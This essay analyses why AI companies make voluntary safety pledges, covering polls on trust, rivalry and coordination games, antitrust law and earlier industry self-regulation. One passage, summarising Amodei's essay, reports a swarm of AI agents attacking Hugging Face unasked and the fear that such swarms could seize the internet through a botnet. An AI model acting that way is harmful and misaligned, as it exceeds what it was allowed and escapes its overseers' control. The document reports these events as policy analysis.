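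Worry about AI has followed a different path from trust in companies. In Pew's surveys, it rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, the months after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed almost level since. The 2023 survey began on 31 July, just after the White House pledge and the launch of the Frontier Model Forum, so the companies made their first joint promises at about the time the public became more worried. This fits the trust explanation, although legislators were also paying more attention to AI in those months.

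People can support regulation without trusting the legislators who would write it. In the Veleonis survey, 58% of voters wanted more federal regulation of AI, but 83% distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly. The public may therefore trust legislators no more than it trusts an unpopular AI company.

Surveys taken after the hacking incidents of summer 2026 mostly concern the technology and the politicians. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 63% in Pew's survey that February. The questions weren't identical, but the incidents don't seem to have changed many minds about the pace of AI. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most American voters don't trust the leaders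 of AI companies to decide in society's best interests.

### Whether pledges raise trust

Trends like these can't isolate the effect of a pledge. Gallup's measure rose in the two years after the first pledges, but people were also getting used to AI. It then fell in 2026, although the companies had not withdrawn their pledges.

One poll found slightly more favourable views of AI after the White House accord, but this is weak evidence that the accord raised trust in AI companies. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in the first five days of October, within a week of the signing, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. The question was about AI rather than the companies, and the accord was only one of that month's news stories about AI. Chance alone could also produce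 a four-point rise between two polls of about a thousand people each. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports another October poll, in which 57% of Americans still said that AI was bad for society.

An experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could randomly divide people into four groups and tell the first about an AI company that has promised nothing, the second about one that has promised to test its models, the third about one whose tests an outside auditor checks, and the fourth about one required by law to test its models. They could then ask everyone Pew's question about confidence in companies. The differences between the groups' answers would show how much trust the promise, the auditor and the law each produced.

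The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues and by Lundgren and Tallberg measured demand for regulation and preferences between regulatory proposals. They did not directly test whether an AI pledge raises trust, and a person can accept a company's authority without trusting the company.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred government authority more strongly than other people did. If the executives who buy AI systems share this preference, self-regulation alone may reassure them less than it reassures other people, even though they include some of the customers AI companies most want to reassure.

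People's beliefs about the companies' motives probably matter too. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 2,064 adults that May, large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to gain power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine. Someone who thinks a company is after power has a reason to dismiss its safety pledge as a tactic, unless the pledge visibly requires the company to give something up.

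There is better evidence that a voluntary programme can protect an industry's reputation after a crisis has damaged it. Barnett and King found that an accident at one American chemical firm did more harm to other chemical firms after a major crisis, and less after the industry founded a self-regulatory programme. Lenox (2004) writes in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the industry started this programme, Responsible Care, in response to its poor public image. But the benefit need not come from safer conduct. Barnett and King note that for several important programmes, researchers have found benefits to firms but no evidence that the programmes limited members' harmful practices.

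### What distrust costs a company

Distrust may do little harm to AI companies' business. In August 2024, 33% of the American adults in Pew's survey said they had ever used a chatbot. In February 2026, 49% said they used one, although confidence in the companies hadn't improved. The questions differ slightly, but the later one was stricter, so the change in wording doesn't explain the rise. The companies' revenue also grew.

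People also keep using products whose answers they doubt. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that in Quinnipiac's surveys, the share of Americans who used AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in about a year, while the share who trusted AI's information most of the time or almost always stayed at about 21%. If people buy from companies they distrust, a company interested only in profit has little reason to spend money on a pledge.

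Distrust seems to keep some customers away. In Pew's February survey, 54% of the adults who didn't use chatbots said a major reason was concern about how their personal information would be used. Those people make up more than a quarter of all American adults. But 60% of the non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, so many of them would stay away even from a company they trusted. A promise to test models for dangerous capabilities also wouldn't do much about privacy.

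The companies are more exposed to public opposition where they need permission, as they do from local authorities when they build data centres. The Pulse of NH reports that about two-thirds of Americans oppose building new data centres, and that opposition is even stronger to those in people's own communities. In the Veleonis survey, a third of voters would oppose a nearby project whatever its details. However, about half of them named electricity, water or other environmental effects as a concern, and hiring an outside auditor would not lower a household's electricity bill. Rugaber and colleagues report that, on the day of the White House accord, Trump said the executives had agreed to give local schools more money or take steps to reduce energy costs. Such promises address the opposition much more directly than a safety pledge does.

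Distrust can lead to lost contracts and new laws, which gives AI companies good reason to make safety pledges. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic still spend more than they take in, and must persuade businesses and government agencies to adopt their products. It also argues that high distrust tends to produce demands for stricter regulation, as banks found after the 2008 financial crisis. A hospital or ministry can refuse to buy from a company it distrusts without any new law, so regaining trust is more than a way to forestall regulation.

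Executives at least talk about public anxiety. On the day of the accord, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that his company had to be able to make confident claims about safety "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety", Rugaber and colleagues report. He was explaining why OpenAI sometimes chose not to train a model. Such remarks are easy to make, but the company had also halted the rollout of a new model the day before, which presumably cost it money.

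A company may also seek public trust as a form of insurance. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a serious accident somewhere in the industry, after which a distrusted company would lose 1,000 and a trusted one 600. Trust is worth 8 a year to the company, even if it attracts no customers in ordinary times. The losses after such an accident can last for decades. Barnett and King noted in 2008 that regulators had not approved a new American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. But this insurance only works if people still believe the company after the accident, when they have the most reason to doubt it. A company that wants this protection should therefore prefer checks that outsiders can see and that its competitors must also pass.

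## The case that rivalry or shared danger is the stronger motive

A company might join a voluntary initiative even if no legislature were about to act and nobody distrusted it. It might favour a standard that it can afford to meet and its rivals can't. Or its executives might think the technology is dangerous, and be willing to take more care if their competitors did too.

### Raising rivals' costs

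In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out that a company can gain by raising its competitors' costs, even if its own costs rise too. Competitors with higher costs have to charge more or sell less, so the company can raise its prices or take their customers.

A safety standard can have this effect if it costs every company about the same amount, regardless of size. In this invented example, a standard requires a testing team and an outside audit, which together cost $20 million a year. Both companies below earn a 15% profit before paying for them.

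| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Profit without the standard | $3 billion | $15 million |
| Profit with the standard | $2.98 billion | Loss of $5 million |

The small developer closes. If half of its business goes to the large developer, the large developer earns an extra $7.5 million, which is less than the $20 million it spent. If ten such rivals close, it earns an extra $75 million and comes out $55 million ahead. If it already had the testing team and the auditor, the standard costs it nothing extra, and it gains even if only one rival closes.

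However, a rival can refuse to join a voluntary standard, so the strategy works only if customers insist on the standard or legislators later make it law. The newsletter AI Central makes this charge about the White House accord of September 2026, whose text says that it may make sense to codify its measures. The signatories already run safety teams and commission outside evaluations, it argues, while open-weight developers and mid-sized competitors would have to start from nothing. Some duties could be impossible for open-weight developers, such as monitoring how people use a model, which a company can do when the model runs on its own computers but not once people have downloaded it.

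Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, has expressed a similar suspicion. On 15 September 2026, he said that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He spoke three days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together, but he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name a company. A month earlier, he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right about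 that, the leading companies have more reason to want barriers, because their lead is not secure.

Competitors make the charge too. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called Amodei's proposal the latest of several attempts by "Silicon Valley incumbents" to shape regulation. Gomez has an interest in saying this because Cohere would benefit from lighter rules, but he may still be right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if compliance cost its rivals nothing, a limit on everyone's speed could help the leading company stay in front.

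It is harder to explain why large companies would favour rules that exempt small ones. Sarah Myers West complains that OpenAI asks only for rules above some threshold of capability, which implies that most small developers would escape them. Such a threshold would still burden a challenger just as it caught up with the leaders.

According to the AI Now Institute, Anthropic first opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. This hesitation is only weak evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants regulation to burden its rivals. A company with that motive should have been more enthusiastic, but the bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have had little effect on small firms.

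### When a promise is enough

A company could make the same pledge because it fears the technology, without any wish to harm a rival. In the table below, two companies each choose between testing a new model carefully and rushing it out. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's. The payoffs are invented and reflect both profit and each company's worry about an accident.

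| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 10, 10 | 2, 7 |
| A rushes | 7, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B is careful, A does better by being careful too, getting 10 rather than the 7 it would get by rushing. If B rushes, A does better by rushing, getting 5 rather than 2. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each company will be careful if it is sure enough that the other will be. With these numbers, A will be careful if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be. A public promise may give each company enough confidence in the other, since neither gains by breaking a promise that the other keeps.

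Assurance gets harder as the number of companies grows. Suppose company A has four rivals that decide independently, and one reckless rival is enough to spoil the result. Each rival must then be about 84% likely to be careful to give a 50% chance that all four are.

Now suppose the companies worry less about accidents or care more about winning, so that rushing while the other company is careful is worth 12 instead of 7.

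| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| A rushes | 12, 2 | 5, 5 |

Each company now does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get 5, when each could have had 10 if neither rushed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to rush doesn't help, because each company would gain 2 by breaking it. The companies need inspectors and a penalty. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to be more than 4, and if they catch one in ten, it has to be more than 20.

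Two rivals may also have different payoffs. If A has the payoffs in the first table and B has those in the second, B will rush, and A will rush too because it knows B will. A company that is sincerely afraid of the technology can therefore behave just like a reckless one until something restrains its rival.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma because any company that slows down alone risks defeat. But a company that slows down alone also does badly in an assurance game. Telling the two games apart requires knowing what a company would do if its rivals had already slowed down. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic's statement in June that it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same.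 A company in an assurance game would do that, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also say it would, because it would like its rivals to stop.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, but that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing the most advanced AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that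 they wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not call for a change of pace now.

Some signatories went further in their own statements. According to Axios, Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the expected acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that people had to coordinate to survive it.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, so it was not a revolt against management. The companies were also under regulatory pressure at the time. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls had made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. The executives who signed may have been frightened, but they also had reason to want a say in what the government did next.

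Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went beyond the letter and called for a slowdown, for two reasons. First, AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he fears that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, he cites a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

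He doesn't propose to halt the training of models. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
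3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says companies should set voluntary standards "in parallel with the regulatory route" because passing laws can take time.

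The plan makes sense for a company in an assurance game. Evaluators inside a company can give its rivals a reason to believe its promises, and Anthropic committed to them without waiting for others. Altman then said OpenAI would do the same. But Anthropic did not unilaterally commit to limiting its own pace, which would have been a much bigger concession. Amodei also writes that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is true if every company slows down equally, which is also what a market leader would want.

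Elon Musk supported Amodei but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A pact covering only releases wouldn't address Amodei's first worry, because companies could keep using unreleased models to build better ones.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment (making models act as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He included OpenAI, which had just released a new model, so his admission is harder to dismiss as marketing.

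### Employees as an audience

A company may also make safety promises because it needs researchers to trust it. Few people can build the most advanced models, and those who can have a choice of employers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

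If Amodei is right, rivalry can spread precautions as well as shut competitors out. Companies would copy each other's safety practices to avoid losing staff, even if no legislation were expected and the public didn't care. However, Amodei is describing his own experience, and his account flatters his company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice because Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits.

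Researchers are harder to fool than the public, because they would have to carry out the promised tests and would notice if nobody did. They can also do a company more harm by leaving. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon said he had resigned partly because the people developing AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. The Indian Express connects his statement with growing public alarm. A company that loses its researchers' trust may therefore also lose the public's.

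### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat some, including agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead explains that a joint pause would, in form, be an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

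Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but that a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

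The law most hinders the kind of pact needed to escape a prisoner's dilemma. A company that pauses on its own, even under public pressure, runs little legal risk because it hasn't agreed to anything. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pact work, but Felstead points out that they would also be evidence of an illegal agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly advises that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from joint investment in safety research by companies that set their own timelines.

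Antitrust law makes weak pledges harder to interpret. A pledge without penalties may be symbolic, or the companies may have wanted penalties but left them out on legal advice. The law might explain why companies don't punish each other for releasing a model early, but it hardly explains why a company would keep an audit of its own safety practices secret.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. Ferguson's suspicion of such requests makes an exemption less likely. Several experts noted that US authorities have said companies may share information about cybersecurity. Altman and Amodei could both be right, since companies can discuss dangers without a waiver but may need one to agree on limits to the speed of AI development.

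On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in Northern California. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow AI progress, which makes subscriptions less valuable. They say most of the agreement took place on the day the essay came out, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they say the coordination began with the July letter.

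The plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow down for safety, but say that a private pact "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and executives praising the same essay in public may not amount to one.

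The legal risk is better evidence of why the executives spoke than the lawsuit is. Amodei knew that a joint slowdown would be "legally challenging" and proposed it anyway. If he had only wanted to reassure the public, he could have proposed only outside evaluators, which require no agreement with competitors. His choice suggests that he feared the technology or wanted to protect Anthropic's lead, and a joint slowdown would serve both motives.

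### Evidence that would separate the motives

A company trying to forestall a law should want the mildest terms that will satisfy legislators, while one trying to burden its rivals may prefer stricter terms if it can bear them more easily. If an AI company lobbied against an exemption for small developers that legislators were ready to grant, a wish to raise rivals' costs would explain this better than a wish to forestall a law. A company trying to burden its rivals would also gain from a technical requirement that customers had never heard of, which would do nothing for public trust. But a company that gave small developers free testing tools or paid for their audits would be lowering its rivals' costs.

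Precautions that nobody outside the company knows about are better evidence of fear. A company that delayed a model because of an unpublished test result, with no bill pending and no scandal to recover from, would gain little favor with legislators or the public. Its own researchers would know about the delay, however, so the company might still be trying to retain them. Sharing a valuable safety technique with competitors would be evidence that the company was not seeking an advantage over them, especially if it could have sold the technique.

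The way a pledge ends can also indicate why a company made it. In an assurance game, even a company that sincerely fears the technology will stop being careful once it believes its rivals are rushing, so a broken pledge doesn't prove that the company was insincere. If the company kept the precaution after a proposed law failed and dropped it only when a rival did, shared danger explains its conduct better than a wish to forestall regulation.

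## What moved earlier industries to regulate themselves

Most of the AI companies' joint pledges are too recent to show how long companies keep such promises after the pressure to make them fades. Chemical manufacturers, electric utilities, internet advertisers and social media platforms made comparable promises years earlier, and researchers have measured what some of them did. All four faced public distrust and the threat of regulation, in different proportions.

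### Chemicals after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King report that executives at other chemical companies soon saw this as their problem too. Insurers became more willing to refuse cover to any company that handled chemicals, whatever its own record.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans who viewed chemical companies favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while the share who viewed them unfavourably rose from 40% to 58%. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt.

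The polls make regaining trust the most obvious motive, and the association named better public perception as a purpose of the programme. But the association's founders had set it up to protect chemical companies from harmful regulation, and it was still committed to keeping the government out. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* mentions research by Givel, who used the association's confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The two motives are hard to separate because the industry's bad reputation worried both the public and the government. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

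The codes contained over 100 management practices, which required companies to have certain procedures but didn't set how much pollution they had to prevent. A company had to reduce its waste continually, for example, but it could choose the amount, and King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year the company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody from outside had to check the report. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no members for failing to follow the codes.

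### What happened to members' pollution

American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. King and Lenox used the reports up to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry.

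In 1990, 130 of these firms belonged to the programme. They tended to be large, to specialise in chemicals and to have names that business students recognised, which makes sense if they joined to protect their reputations. They also tended to pollute more than similar firms. This could be because heavier polluters have more to learn from their competitors' methods, or because they have more need to appear respectable.

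Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have improved non-members' conduct more than members', because it drew outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined.

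King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the programme had made its members worse. When they controlled for permanent differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that estimate relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

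Companies also chose whether to join, which makes the programme's effect harder to measure. If the companies that found it hardest to cut pollution were also the keenest to join, members would have improved slowly even if the programme had helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by using the fact that a company joins as a whole, but each of its plants pollutes separately. For example, pressure from local officials in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, which would make it cheaper for all of Dow to join. That pressure should have no direct effect on a Dow plant in Louisiana. So if Louisiana plants whose owners joined for such reasons pollute more or less than similar plants whose owners didn't join, the programme is the likely cause. This assumes that Dow doesn't bring the cleaner methods it adopted in New Jersey to Louisiana.

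*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), the published version of the study, applied this method and a related one to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of cuts. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample, found no average difference in pollution per employee, and only some versions of its analysis showed increases of 7% to 9% in toxic air pollution per employee. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version supports the idea that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

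The codes covered more than pollution. Members' plants do seem to have had fewer accidents than comparable plants outside the programme, although estimates of the difference vary widely. Accidents attract news coverage that gradual chemical releases usually don't, so a company that cared mainly about its reputation would have had reason to work harder on preventing accidents.

### How a programme can protect a reputation without cleaner plants

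Barnett and King used share prices to measure what chemical accidents cost other companies. They studied 735 firms with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000, and 92 accidents that killed or injured someone. For each accident, they compared how other firms' shares moved over the following five days with the movement expected from the wider stock market. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme.

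Before Bhopal, an accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3% on average. The drop was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after the programme began. The number of days since Bhopal did not explain the change, which suggests that investors were not simply forgetting the disaster. The improvement was concentrated in accidents at members' plants, as would be expected if the programme was responsible.

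These results are consistent with the findings on pollution. Members gave thousands of plant tours and told local officials about the risks. The association spent millions on advertising and organised a faster response to emergencies. After visiting an Exxon plant, one city manager said, "I don't harbor the fears that I had." Barnett and King argue that people who already understand a risk learn less from an accident, so they are less likely to see it as a sign of something worse.

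Suppose, with invented numbers, that people near a plant think there is a 10% chance that the industry is careless. They believe a careless industry has a 50% chance of an accident in a given year, and a careful one has a 10% chance. If an accident happens, they should raise their estimate that the industry is careless from 10% to 36%. Now suppose companies had already convinced them that even a careful industry has a 30% chance of an accident. After the same accident, their estimate should rise only to 16%. The companies have avoided more than half of the damage to their reputation without changing anything inside the plant.

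This isn't necessarily deceptive. If accidents happen even at careful plants, the tours have left people better informed. But the companies would benefit in the same way if they were careless and the tours were misleading. Barnett and King did not measure what companies told their neighbours, so they can't show whether honest or misleading tours were more common. King and Lenox are more suspicious, describing membership as a potential "smoke screen" that makes companies look alike, so that outsiders can no longer pick out the bad ones. After an accident, a company could also point to its membership as proof that it had followed accepted practice.

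It is still unclear why so many companies joined. According to Barnett and King, members got no more protection from other firms' accidents than non-members did, so a company could have stayed out and had the same benefit. The largest companies may have had enough at stake to join anyway. Smaller ones may have had less choice, because chemical companies buy much of what other chemical companies make, and a big customer can insist that its suppliers take part. Barnett and King mention this pressure from customers but say the evidence for it is anecdotal.

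Publicity about the members' poor record eventually changed Responsible Care. In 2002 the industry answered its critics by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 members needed third-party certification. King writes on a Tuck School of Business page that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. This may be too optimistic about pollution. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on average. Certifiers can confirm that a company has the right procedures even if its emissions have not changed.

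### Electric utilities and the threat of a carbon law

American electric utilities were much more open about wanting to avoid a law. In 1993 President Clinton promised to bring US greenhouse gas emissions back to their 1990 levels by 2000, and his administration was considering a tradable permit system that would have capped companies' emissions. The utilities' trade associations negotiated a voluntary alternative, called Climate Challenge, with the Department of Energy. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) quotes a statement on the department's website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". A year into the programme, the president of the Edison Electric Institute, the largest of these associations, said that utilities would continue their voluntary work "while opposing government and international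 mandates". The forestalling explanation predicts such statements, but companies rarely make them so plainly.

German industry made a similar bargain in 1995. Its main associations agreed to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2005, and the government indicated that it would not introduce an energy tax.

The American utilities promised less. Each one chose its own target for 2000, reported its progress every year and met the department occasionally to discuss it. The department reviewed the reports but could not punish a utility that missed its target, and the founding agreement allowed any utility to leave "without penalty". By 2000 utilities had signed 124 agreements, and the signatories accounted for about 60% of the industry's carbon emissions in 1990.

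Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 utilities, which produced 61% of US electricity between 1995 and 2000. They compared utilities that stayed out of the programme with early and late joiners. The early joiners helped to design the programme during more than a year of negotiations, then signed at a ceremony in March 1995, which Vice President Al Gore attended. The late joiners signed afterwards.

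The early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states and depended more on state and federal regulators. They were also more visible to the public and had closer ties to the trade association. This fits the prediction that the firms a rule would hit hardest volunteer first. But many early joiners had also begun to cut their emissions before the programme started, and the government had suggested it might credit recorded reductions against future legal requirements. For these utilities, joining was a cheap way to get credit for work they had already done. Joining might also push their less advanced competitors to spend money on catching up.

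Late joiners were under less political pressure and had invested much less in reducing emissions, but staying out had begun to look bad. Nine months after the ceremony, the Council on Economic Priorities, a non-profit, put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined Climate Challenge. A utility that signed after seeing that list could avoid the same embarrassment at very little cost. So the threat of a law seems to have started the programme, while concern for reputation brought in some later members.

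After joining Climate Challenge, early joiners cut their emissions more than non-participants did, but late joiners didn't. When Delmas and Montes-Sancho counted all the members together, they found no significant difference between participants and non-participants. The pressure early joiners were already under may partly explain their larger cuts, since some of them would probably have cut emissions without the programme.

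In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial facilities that had promised the EPA to look for their own violations and report them. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. One plausible reason is that a manager who makes a promise only to escape a threat has no reason to keep it once the threat has passed. Facilities with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through. A regulator that wants companies to police themselves should therefore keep inspecting them, and should not expect the worst offenders to reform just because they have promised to.

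### Online privacy in the United States

In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told Congress that most commercial websites collected personal information, that few told visitors what they did with it, and that self-regulation had so far fallen short. Companies responded with new privacy codes, alliances and seals. In 1999 the FTC decided that they had made enough progress that a general privacy law wasn't needed yet. A new survey in 2000 persuaded a majority of the commissioners to ask Congress to legislate. The pressure eased when Congress didn't do so and, in 2001, a new chairman said that the FTC would concentrate on enforcing existing laws.

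Advertising companies founded the Network Advertising Initiative during the most threatening part of this period. These companies tracked people across websites to choose which advertisements to show them. After the FTC held a workshop on the practice in late 1999, the companies negotiated principles with its staff, and the commission published them in July 2000. Members agreed to tell people about the tracking and let them opt out. The FTC praised the principles but still wanted a law, partly because the principles could not bind companies that stayed out.

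Robert Gellman and Pam Dixon followed this and several similar programmes in *Many Failures* (2011), a history for the World Privacy Forum. They concluded that companies set up the programmes when regulation threatened and let them fade once the threat passed. A group of data brokers formed in 1997 shut down its programme in 2001. The Network Advertising Initiative lost most of its members after 2000, then grew again when the FTC returned to online advertising later in the decade.

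Gellman and Dixon were writing for an advocacy group that distrusts self-regulation, and the dot-com crash could also explain the timing. It put many internet advertising companies out of business, which would have shrunk any association they belonged to. But the crash doesn't explain why companies' interest revived when the regulator's did. Americans kept worrying about their privacy in between, so a company that wanted to regain their trust would have had good reason to keep the programme going. This is fairly strong evidence that companies were trying to forestall regulation.

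Privacy seals were aimed more directly at the public. A website could pay TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, for the right to display a seal as a sign to visitors that it respected their privacy. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared lists of certified sites with the results of an independent service that checked websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. He found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it.

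His finding closely matches the theory of unchecked labels. TRUSTe also earned its fees from the sites it certified, so it had a reason not to turn them away. Edelman's test is limited because a site can send no spam and still misuse personal data, or the reverse. But the FTC later accused TRUSTe of skipping many of the yearly checks it had promised, and TRUSTe settled in 2014. Edelman found better results for a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which screened sites more carefully. This suggests the fault lay in how TRUSTe ran its programme rather than in the idea of a seal.

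### The European code on disinformation

In Europe, a voluntary code gradually became part of how a law works. By 2018 officials were worried about foreign interference in elections, and the news that Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users had made the public angrier. The European Commission called on online platforms to write a code of practice on disinformation before the 2019 European elections, and warned that it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were among the first to sign, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later.

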